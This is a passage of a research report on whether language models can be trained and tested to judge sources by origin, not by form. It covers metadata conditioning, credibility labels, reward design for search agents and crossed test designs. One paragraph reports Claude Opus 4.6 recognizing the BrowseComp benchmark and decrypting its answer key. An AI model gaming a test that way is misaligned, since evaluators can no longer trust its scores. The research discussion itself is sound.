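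Milloy's website, JunkScience.com, is good evidence that he runs the site, but it is poor evidence of his expertise. Speaker biographies and author pages often copy what people write about themselves, so a model could find the same description on five sites and mistake it for outside confirmation. The model needs results that the author did not write. The rubric cites Wikipedia and a 2005 article in *Mother Jones* for the statement that Milloy has "close and long-standing financial ties to oil companies".

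**The number of independent sources.** If Wikipedia relied on *Mother Jones* for that statement, the two count as one source. Models are prone to miss this. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favored evidence they found early or repeatedly. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a software test for copies that checks whether a report names any new people, places or organizations. The test caught most copies that language models had reworded, but few of the ordinary news reports that shared a source with another report. A model may therefore have to trace each report's information to its source.

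The rubric cites a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which found that Canada has fewer fires than before but that they burn a larger area and displace more people. Milloy's statistic is therefore a correct count of fires but a misleading answer to the user's question. A model that stopped after learning about the author's background might wrongly reject the statistic, while one that checked only the number of fires might accept the article's conclusion.

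A good answer would tell the user that the number of fires has fallen while the damage has grown, and would cite CBC or the government data. If it mentioned Milloy's article, it would explain that the article leaves out the area burned and that Milloy reportedly has ties to the oil industry.

This investigation is fairly easy because other people have written about both the magazine and the author. If the same article had appeared in a small local paper, the searches might have found nothing about the publisher. Mistral's check on *The Jackson Sun* reported no public record of a failed fact-check, which may only mean that no fact-checker has ever looked at the paper.

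By Bayes' rule, a missing outside record can be only weak evidence against a local paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of careful local papers and 5% of careless ones have a favorable outside record. If a paper is initially as likely to be careful as careless, finding no record multiplies the odds that it is careful by 80 ÷ 95, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 46%. A missing record is stronger evidence against a large national publisher, because a careful one would nearly always have left a record. A model will be unfair to small publishers if it treats every missing record as a bad sign, and too generous to new hoax sites if it treats a missing record as a clean one.

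The last difficulty is the amount of searching and reading. Schlichtkrull's procedure uses six queries and up to 30 results for each, so it may process 180 documents to check one publisher. An answer that draws on ten publishers could require 60 queries and 1,800 documents. The fact-checker who investigated the Employment Policies Institute needed only a few pages because she chose promising results and stopped when she had learned enough.

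Developers can save money by storing the results of checks on publishers, as long as they update them when a site changes owners. But an unfamiliar author or a new claim still needs a fresh search. The agent has to decide each time whether another query is worth running, and that decision depends partly on what its training rewarded.

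## Can training teach a model which sources to trust?

Training can change how much weight a model gives to different sources, but most methods so far teach it to follow a label or score that somebody else supplies. A few recent projects reward parts of source criticism, such as noticing that two pages repeat the same original report, but none trains a model to find out who is behind a page.

### How a preference for form could arise

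During pretraining, a model learns to predict text without labels showing which statements are true. If formal texts are right more often than informal ones, the model could still learn to associate formality with truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these sources into a "truthful persona". In their account, when a prompt resembles the writing of that group, the model continues it as a member of the group would.

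They tested the idea on Alpaca, a small open model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers to 80% of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the remaining questions from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58%, according to human judges. The test questions concerned unrelated facts, so the model had apparently learned something general. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a second collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

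Joshi and colleagues then trained a tiny model from scratch on equations labeled with the names of invented sources. The equations used four made-up operators, each with a right and a wrong meaning, so that combining 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 and incorrectly give 1. In one version, some sources were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. The researchers then showed the model new sources that used three of the operators, and it predicted that a source that was right about those three would also be right about the fourth. In the other version, each original source was right about only some operators, and the model did not make this prediction.

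This experiment shows that a model can group sources by accuracy and apply that grouping to new cases. The equations had no style, so it doesn't show that models group sources by formality. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features the larger model used, or whether those features have any real connection with truth. The link between formal style and belief is still a conjecture.

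Quality filters are another possible cause. Developers discard much of the text they download, and many use a program that scores each page by its wording. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web. They ran it on articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Articles from rural schools scored lower than those from urban ones, even after adjusting for local wealth and education.

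Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the scores. With that many articles, they would very likely have detected a large difference.

This filter therefore clearly selected for form and subject, not reliability. The study didn't compare models trained with and without the filter to see which texts they believed, and the filter's effect on this is hard to predict. A filter that selects purely by form removes informal pages but doesn't change the accuracy of the formal ones. It gives a model no new reason to associate formality with truth, though it may leave too few accurate informal texts to correct that association.

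A third possible reason models defer to form is that they lack information about origin. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers routinely strip out each document's source, author and date before pretraining. A model that seldom learns where a text came from has to rely more on what the text itself contains, including its style. It is still a guess that this makes models defer to form. One way to test it would be to put the information back, which several teams have done, though to study a different question.

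### Putting web addresses back into pretraining

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents preceded by information about them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, appears above each document, and the model learns to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents alone so that it also works without addresses. The cooldown matters because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when no addresses were supplied, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally.

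With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7%. The MeCo model, with 1.6 billion parameters, needed 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach that score, a third fewer than the 240 billion a normally trained model of the same size needed. Each figure comes from a single training run, but MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

This result does not show that the model had learned which websites to take seriously. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, the average was again 56.7%. A string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" contains no information about the publisher, so the model can use it only to identify which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another language model, such as "Technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%, and they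 contain no information about who published the text.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations but do not test one against the other. The model may learn which groups of documents are more useful and learn more from them, which would be a rudimentary form of source criticism. Or the grouping may simply help it organize a large, varied collection, without distinguishing better groups from worse ones.

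The addresses also give users a way to steer the finished model. A MeCo model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, appeared above each question. It answered 53.6% correctly with the address of a 4chan message board and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com helped too. This shows that the model adjusts its writing to suit a label, which is different from deciding whether to believe a document that carries the label.

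Later studies have narrowed the claim. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, a model of similar size trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach the score that the normal model reached after 100 billion. The gain appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples. With the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the normal model 46.7%. Without them, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. The same team also trained a model by the MeCo procedure and found no improvement over normal training, perhaps because the team used different data and testing software.

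That team at first concluded that only web addresses speed up training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, revised this after testing more detailed versions of the other information:

| Information above each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded to one of three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3% |
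| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3% |

The successful kinds of information are all finely detailed. A quality score comes from a program that rates how educational the text is, so it doesn't identify who published the page. Combining the score with the address gave no lasting benefit over using just one of them. A full address may also help simply because its last part often summarizes the page and so reveals some of the words to come.

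Metadata conditioning is therefore a promising way to train models efficiently, but these studies provide little evidence about trust. They measured general ability, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and did not test whether a model trained with addresses is more likely to believe a claim from a good site than the same claim from a bad one. *Beyond URLs* also describes a related method, source-aware training, which attaches an identifier to each document so that the model can later cite the documents it learned from. That would at least preserve the link between a remembered claim and its source, which ordinary pretraining loses.

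### Learning more from a source with a good record

The addresses left open whether a model can learn that one source is reliable and then absorb more of what it says. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests this directly. In the paper, a model internalizes a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will tell someone who wants to visit the tower to go to Rome.

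The experiment uses facts about famous people, whose names the researchers replaced with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". It has two stages of fine-tuning:

1. **Learning the sources' records.** The model reads definitions that link an alias to a person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. The model also reads questions and answers about each alias. Definitions with one tag always fit the answers: xyz turns out to have been a queen. Definitions with the other tag never fit. If one of them links "abc" to Socrates, the answers might say that abc lived in the United Kingdom.
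2. **Reading new statements.** The model reads definitions of new aliases with the same two tags. This time there are no questions and answers, so the tag is the only clue to whether a definition is right.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, so it had internalized more from that source. The tags were random strings, and the team repeated the experiment 20 times with new ones, so the difference must come from what the model learned in the first stage. In effect, the model had learned how much to learn from each source, although the training didn't reward this. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

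The effect was small. It was larger for direct questions about the name behind an alias, although the model answered fewer of those correctly. It increased with model size and became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know the reason for one of their results. The second stage included some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind those aliases, the model did better than it had for the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable source, one would expect an unknown source to rank below it. Perhaps the first stage made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, and to the unreliable one most of all. When they ran both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The result matters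 in practice because learning to discount a known bad source may not make a model any more cautious about one it has never seen, such as a new hoax site.

In another variation, the researchers made the reliable source wrong about 5% of its aliases and the unreliable source right about 5%. The model internalized the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's right ones, even though its training data included questions and answers that showed which definitions were right. The source's reputation influenced the model more than the evidence about the particular statement did, which is the habit Langlois and Seignobos warned historians against.

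The model also seems not to have stored the source of what it learned. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias, and the classifier couldn't identify which tag the definition had carried. The tag probably affected how strongly the model learned the definition, not whether it retrieved the definition later. The training provides some evidence for this. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the pushes from reliable-tag definitions were more closely aligned with those from the matching questions and answers, so learning such a definition also improved the answers.

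All of these experiments used artificial data, and it is uncertain how much the effect matters in real pretraining, where sources don't come with consistent tags and rarely have perfect records. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also point out a danger, which arises because a source's record in training depends on how well it agrees with the other training data. If a conspiracy theory fills enough of that data, sources that repeat it will look reliable, and the model may learn more readily from whatever else they publish.

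### Fine-tuning a model to resist repetition

Fine-tuning can address a narrower fault. As an earlier section described, models in *Whose Facts Win?* preferred a government record to a social media post until the post appeared twice. The researchers corrected most of this in Gemma 3 4B by training a copy of the model to imitate the original. The original, which stays fixed, sees two conflicting tables once each. The copy sees the same tables, sometimes with one of them repeated, and training penalizes any difference between its answer and the original's:

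> penalty = 0.2 × difference without repetition + 0.8 × difference with repetition

The copy thus learns to answer as though the repetition weren't there. The training examples concerned only 12 fictional people, places and things, and their sources were newspapers and private individuals. The researchers tested the model on 361 others, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and added a prompt that told it to consider credibility. These are the results in percentage points:

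| Comparison | Shift caused by repetition, before | After | Preference for the government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government record against a record with no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government record against a social media record | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The first row is the basis for the paper's headline claim that the method reduces the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. The test used kinds of sources that were absent from the training, so the model had learned a fairly general rule. However, the figures combine the effects of training and prompting. The repeated tables were also exact copies, whereas web articles that share an origin usually differ in wording, and the researchers say they don't know whether the method would work in more realistic settings.

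The method also can't improve a model's judgment of sources, because it trains a copy of the model to match the original's judgment. If the original trusted a tabloid over a scientific academy, the copy would learn to do so consistently.

### Fine-tuning a model to use credibility labels

Another approach is to tell the model how credible each source is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each retrieved document and trained models to take the labels into account. They prepared about 15,000 questions with labeled documents, then gave GPT-3.5 each question and its correct answer and had it write an explanation that referred to both the documents and their labels. They trained the smaller models on these explanations.

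The labels in the training data measured relevance, since they came from a search program's score for how well a document matched the question. A model trained this way has learned that it should prefer documents marked "high", and nothing about what makes a source reliable. For testing, the researchers used a broader rule:

> credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced for old documents) and (reliability of the source)

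The most interesting test for source criticism uses 480 news quiz questions with four options each. For every genuine article, the model also saw three fake ones written by language models to support a wrong answer. The genuine article came from a reputable news site and counted as a reliable source, while the fakes counted as unreliable. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
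|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on labels | not reported | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labels | not reported | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% |

Training on labels clearly helped, but most of Llama's improvement, from 21.3% to 38.3%, came from ordinary practice at answering questions from documents. The table's second row shows this with a model trained on the same questions without labels or explanations. The special training added about 6 points. Mistral improved far more, but the table has no comparable row to show how much of that came from the labels. Pan and colleagues also describe existing models as having little sensitivity to credibility labels, yet on this test ChatGPT gained almost 18 points from labels with no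 special training. The labels lowered the largest Llama model's score.

The researchers knew which articles were fake because they had commissioned them, so the labels were more accurate than any real system could make them. Pan and colleagues list assessing credibility among the problems they have yet to solve. Until then, a model trained to obey such labels is only as reliable as whoever assigns them. The training could also make the model easier to fool if a web page can imitate the label in its own text.

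The study supports keeping doubtful documents and marking them as doubtful. On six datasets, the trained model did better with all the labeled documents than other models did without the low-credibility ones, because some of the discarded documents were useful.

Some researchers try to produce the labels without human ratings. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from its distance to the other documents in the context. If closeness to the others counts in a document's favor, such a method will work when most of the documents are sound but fail in a data void, where a false article's nearest neighbors may be copies of it.

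### What rewards teach a searching agent

A model that searches the web chooses its own sources, so it has to learn more than how to read a labeled document. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning. The model tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

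That score doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. An agent that confirmed a date in two independent archives earns the same point as one that took it from three copies of a single blog post. Training on correct answers discourages bad sources a little, since they lead to errors, but only if some training questions would lead a careless agent to find and believe a falsehood.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for evidence, called CaRR. Their training questions require several linked facts, such as the identity of a film's director and then of that director's birthplace. A language model splits each question into separate statements. Another checks whether the agent named the people and things involved, whether the pages it cited support each statement, and whether the supported statements form an unbroken chain to the answer. The score for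 evidence is the share of statements that pass all three checks, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The total is:

> reward = 0.7 × correct answer + 0.3 × correct answer × score for evidence

An attempt with the right answer and an evidence score of one half therefore gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets zero however well the agent cites it. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, an agent with 30 billion parameters scored 24.8% after this training, compared with 18.9% after training on correct answers alone.

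The reward makes an agent show its evidence, which helps anyone who wants to check it. But the reward depends on whether the cited page contains the claim, not on whether the page is reliable. If a fan fiction story states the required fact, citing it counts as much as citing a national archive.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "source-aware", but "source" here means either the model's own memory or the retrieved text. At each step, the agent writes down what it remembers about a question without seeing its earlier reasoning, and separately retrieves three passages. It then declares which of the two it is using. It earns a reward for a correct answer, for following the required format, and for an answer that matches the declared source. This training is meant to stop the agent from inventing evidence when a search returns incomplete results. In a model with 3 billion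 parameters, such fabrication occurred in about 4% of answers, compared with 16% for an agent trained with an earlier method, a reduction of 74.8%.

An agent that admits it is relying on memory is easier to check, so this improves transparency. But every passage came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the agent never had to choose between a good publisher and a bad one. *STAMP* (2026) uses "provenance" in yet another sense, to mean the search or page visit that first turned up a piece of evidence. Training can then reward that step. An agent could become excellent at tracking down claims and reporting exactly where it found them while still believing whatever it found.

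### Rewarding independence and the handling of conflict

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) describes the method that comes closest to rewarding source judgment. The researchers began with 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. Yet 33.2% of them cited several web pages that went back to a single original source, so the additional pages provided no independent confirmation.

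The researchers turned the historian's questions about witnesses into a series of checks:

1. The answer cites a relevant document for a main claim.
2. At least two of the cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents go back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the retrieved documents disagree, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If they agree, the answer claims no more and no less than they support. If they disagree, it says which source takes which side.
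6. When sources disagree, the answer weighs their authority, their dates and their internal consistency.

An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Few real answers reached the later checks, so the team rewrote answers and, where necessary, added documents to create examples of every kind of failure. They made the added documents look like ordinary web pages and put them in random positions, so that a model couldn't work out the right score by spotting them. They then trained a small reward model, which scores another model's answers. The version with 4 billion parameters gave exactly the right score to 83.9% of the test examples.

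They used this program to train Qwen3 8B. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored its answers to 512 questions, and the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to handle sources better, though about 60% of the answers still failed at least one of those checks.

Several features of the training setup limit what the model learned. The documents for each question were already fixed, so the model did no searching. Every document came with a stated level of authority, so the model had to use that information but didn't have to discover it. The reward also did not depend on whether the answer was true, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of handling evidence well.

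The scale also caps the score at 2 for an answer that relies on one excellent source, such as an election commission's official count. If the documents all go back to one origin, an honest answer can't score above 3, and a model could score higher only by presenting copies as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues recognize this risk and examine such questions separately. A better reward might give full marks to an answer that states plainly that all its evidence comes from one origin.

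### A training set in which form predicts nothing

If models learn to trust text that looks authoritative because such text tends to be true in their training data, one remedy is to add data in which an authoritative look doesn't go with being true. The design below is a proposal, and none of the training sets described above follows it.

The set would contain many fictional publishers, some careful and some careless, each with a history that the model can look up. Each would publish in both respectable and disreputable forms. With invented numbers, the claims could look like this:

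| Form of the text | Publisher's process | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | Careful | 90% |
| Encyclopedia entry | Careless | 30% |
| Forum post | Careful | 90% |
| Forum post | Careless | 30% |

If the four kinds are equally common, 60% of both the encyclopedia entries and the forum posts are true, so form doesn't help predict whether a claim is true. A model that accepted every encyclopedia entry and rejected every forum post would be right 50% of the time. A model that identified who was behind each text, accepted claims from careful publishers and rejected the rest would be right 80% of the time. Training that rewards correct verdicts would therefore favor looking at origin.

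The designers would first decide what each publisher claims, using an accurate process for the careful publishers and a sloppy one for the rest. A single writer, human or machine, would then put all the claims into their different forms, because the model could go back to judging by style if the careful publishers' texts were also better written.

Some training texts should also carry somebody else's name, with the true address available to a model that checks. If the name above a text were always genuine, the model would learn to believe names, as many models already do. The pages about each publisher should include the publisher's praise of itself and several copies of the same review. Otherwise, a model could learn to count favorable pages, which would be as easy to exploit as trusting a long reference list.

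Some publishers should have no outside record. For them, the best verdict is a probability near the average for unknown publishers, and the reward should penalize confidence in either direction. Other cases should let the model compare a claim with direct evidence and catch a careful publisher's occasional mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result with the imperfect tags suggests that a model would otherwise rely too much on the publisher's reputation.

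The main risk is that the model would learn to discount form too much. Form still has some value as evidence on the real web, and may have a good deal in some specialized collections. A model trained only on this set might ignore a useful clue when it lacks the time or means to look anything up. Mixing the set with ordinary documents would reduce that risk, but the right proportion is unknown and would change as imitation becomes more common. The fictional publishers would also have to vary enough that the model learns to investigate sources in general, rather than the habits of one artificial world.

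## How can source criticism be tested fairly?

A fair test has to vary a text's form, source label and actual origin separately, and include true claims as well as false ones. Otherwise nobody can tell whether training has taught a model to judge sources or only to distrust what it reads. Each existing test meets some of these requirements.

### What existing tests mix together

In the SMeL Test, Ahdritz and Kleiman changed style and web address together. *Whose Facts Win?* removed differences in style but used invented sources, so it measures only the effect of a label. Neither test can show whether a model would discover that a label is false.

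Asking models for their opinion of sources is no substitute for observing their answers, as the credibility ratings in Wan and colleagues' experiment showed. *Whose Facts Win?* also asked its 13 models directly which kind of source was more credible in each of 15 pairs. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the models stated a stronger preference than their answers to factual questions had shown, and in 38 they stated the opposite preference.

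In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) varied several properties of a source, but never in combination. They gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite conclusions about a future risk score. In one experiment, the more recent source was always right. In another, the source without signs of unreliability was right. In a third, direct observations were right and a software tool's forecast was wrong. The models followed recency more consistently than reliability, but the experiments don't show what they would do if the newer source were also less reliable.

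The signs of unreliability were also unequal. An unreliable summary came with a statement that its observations were incomplete or corrupted, while an unreliable series of numbers was missing half its values. The eight remaining values could still show a trend, so a model had some reason to keep using them. Models also did better when the correct source came last, so a fair test needs to present sources in both orders.

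A test can also mislead through its standard for a correct answer. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026; not the benchmark of the same name by Khurana and colleagues) had five models rank web domains by authority. It compared their rankings with PageRank, a score based on how many important pages link to a site. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation with PageRank was 0.74 when the model saw only the domain names and 0.63 when it also saw text from each site. Yao and colleagues take such results as evidence that authority is distinct from style. But PageRank measures prominence, so a model that rightly marked down a famous site after reading a bad page on it would score lower.

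### A crossed design

A better test would present each claim in every combination of form and origin. The designers would write the claim up as an encyclopedia entry and as a forum post, with the same facts, evidence and degree of certainty. They would attribute each version either to a publisher with a good record or to an unknown one. The model would see one version at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts false claims at these rates:

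| Form | Publisher with a good record | Unknown publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 60% | 55% |
| Forum post | 25% | 20% |

The effect of form is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of origin is the average difference between the columns:

> form effect = ((60 − 25) + (55 − 20)) ÷ 2 = 35 points
>
> origin effect = ((60 − 55) + (25 − 20)) ÷ 2 = 5 points

This model judges mostly by form. A simpler test that compared only the encyclopedia entry from the good publisher with the forum post from the unknown one would show a 40-point gap, which somebody could easily mistake for good judgment of sources.

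The test also has to be large enough. With 100 different claims in each of the four groups, the margin of error for the origin effect is about 9 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 5-point effect from zero. With 400 in each group, it is about 4.5 points. Using the same claims in all four groups would usually narrow the margin, because the groups would no longer differ in how plausible their claims are.

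All the claims in this example are false, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, as it would on MisBench's detection test. It would also show no effect of form. Testing true claims in the same four versions would reveal the problem, because the model would reject those too. The next table adds true claims and a pattern that training could aim for. Its numbers are also invented.

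| Version | False claims accepted now | True claims accepted now | False claims, goal | True claims, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry, good record | 60% | 85% | 30% | 90% |
| Encyclopedia entry, unknown publisher | 55% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Forum post, good record | 25% | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Forum post, unknown publisher | 20% | 45% | 10% | 50% |

In the target outcome, form makes no difference, while a good record raises acceptance by 20 percentage points for false claims and 40 for true ones. The model accepts fewer false claims on average (20% instead of 40%) and slightly more true ones (70% instead of 65%). It accepts more of the false forum posts from the good publisher than before (30% instead of 25%). That increase is reasonable, because anyone who trusts a usually accurate source will sometimes believe its mistakes.

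If a model knew only the form and the publisher, it would accept true and false claims at the same rate within each row. Any gap between the two rates has to come from other evidence, such as a second document about the same event, so the designers have to supply that evidence.

They also need care when they combine the results into one score. If half of the good publisher's claims in the test are false, the publisher's record in the test contradicts its reputation, and a model gains nothing by trusting it. One solution is to weight the results by the publisher's usual accuracy. If the good publisher is right 90% of the time, a model that reached the goal would judge its claims correctly at this rate:

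> 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

The 70% is the share of the publisher's false claims that the model rejects.

If the experimenter types the publisher's good record into the prompt, that record is only another label. To test whether a model responds to actual origin, the designers have to let it find out the origin for itself. They could build a closed collection of web pages about the publishers and give the model a search tool. As in the training set proposed in the previous section, some texts would carry somebody else's name. With two forms, two labels, two origins, and true and false claims, each subject would need 16 versions. Systems in DRAGUN already search a fixed collection of web pages, so the search part of this design is practical.

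### Fictional facts, real facts and models that notice

Invented facts ensure that the answer isn't already in a model's training data, and designers can replace any that later leak into it. But Ahdritz and Kleiman report that models occasionally suspected that the facts in their test were fictional. A model that rejects a claim because it suspects the claim was invented for a test may appear to judge sources well without having assessed the source.

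Real facts avoid this problem, but a model may already know them, and they can change. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that 46% of the questions in their Japanese benchmark, including whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, had answers that could change. They therefore tied every label to a date. Running a crossed test with both invented and real facts would help, because similar effects in both would suggest that suspicion of fiction was not the cause.

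Models can also recognize a well-known test. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the BrowseComp benchmark while taking it and decrypted the answer key. In one version of the test, Anthropic later flagged 11 more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. A closed collection of pages would keep a model away from answer keys on the open web but might also make the test easier to recognize.

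### Grading by another model

A simple program can score multiple-choice answers, but researchers often use another language model to grade summaries and reports. If the grader gives credit for form, it will reward the fault that the test should detect.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a way to check grading models by planting errors in a report on 25 subjects. The errors included false facts, working links to irrelevant pages, and plausible sources that did not support the text. People reviewed the correct labels, so the researchers could compare each model's grades with a known standard. A test of source criticism would need another kind of planted error, in which the cited page fully supports the text but comes from a publisher with a bad record.

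Even people disagree about such grades. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had two people label 222 chatbot answers for faults such as flattery and missing warnings. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.79 after they discussed their differences. The grading model matched the final labels about 87% of the time.

In the crossed design, a grader error rate of 13% would shrink every measured effect by about a quarter if the errors were equally common in both directions, so a form effect of 35 points would look like 26. Errors that depended on form would be worse, since they could create an effect that didn't exist or hide a real one.

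### Scoring agents by the sources they cite

Several benchmarks from 2026 examine the citations of research agents, but they mostly check whether a page supports a claim, not who is behind the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether the cited pages were accessible, relevant and consistent with the claims. The models had the most trouble with consistency. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines whether the cited web addresses exist at all. While the bixonimania preprint was online, a chatbot that cited it for a claim about the disease could have passed all these checks.

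The experts who wrote the answer key for *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) considered provenance. They gave priority to sources in the top two tiers of their ranking and recorded whether independent sources agreed, disagreed or were missing. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but an agent could still reach a correct answer through a poor source.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, to check the sources cited by four AI search engines. Pangram flagged about 16% of them. This measures one part of provenance, how a page was written, but only indirectly, because Pangram infers the process from the wording. A page written by AI can also be accurate.

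Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of the sources themselves in *SourceBench*. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems had returned for 100 queries, and had a language model score each source from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. On a combined scale up to 100, GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89.1, and those of the search tool Tavily scored lowest, at 78.3.

Much of this rubric rewards form. A page gets top marks for a clinical or academic tone, an author with linked credentials, and a physical address and phone number. Government and university domains automatically get the top mark for authority. The grading model reads vertically, using the page and its metadata without searching for what others say about the publisher. The industry-backed Employment Policies Institute might do as well on this rubric as on the checklists that Wineburg and McGrew criticized.

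The grader also relied on few human judgments. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and Jin and colleagues apparently used the same pages to adjust the grader and to measure its accuracy. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, a search tool that came third.

Ceron and colleagues instead used outside ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They recorded which sites three models retrieved with web search for the questions in WildSEEK, their collection of 3,077 real questions that people had put to chatbots. They then kept the news, scientific, government, encyclopedic and archival sites and looked up their ratings. The table separates factual questions from analytical ones, which call for comparison, advice or judgment. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how much of the retrieved material the ratings cover.

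| Model and type of question | Rated sources with high credibility | Rated sources with low credibility | Retrieved sources with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | 77.0% | 0.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, analytical | 75.8% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 67.1% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, analytical | 71.7% | 4.0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, factual | 63.2% | 2.1% | 14% |
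| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, analytical | 70.1% | 4.1% | 7% |

The ranking therefore depends on a small part of what the models retrieved. This is partly because the researchers deliberately excluded shops, blogs and social media, but those sites may also have influenced the answers. The ratings cover only Western sources, and Ceron and colleagues advise using different ratings for tests in other languages.

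Better source ratings did not go with more accurate answers. Gemini had the lowest share of highly rated sources on factual questions, yet its answers were the most accurate with search. Search raised its accuracy score from 0.867 to 0.916 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4's barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. This is weak evidence about sources in general, because it covers only three models and the scores came from an automated fact-checker. But it does show that a site's rating can't substitute for measuring an answer's accuracy.

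An agent could also raise its score by citing a few large news organizations for everything. GPT-5.4 had the best ratings but retrieved only 802 different domains for the factual questions, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. The scores don't show which sources an agent rejected, either. If its search engine returned only good sites, an agent could get an excellent score without judging sources at all.

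### When the model has to choose

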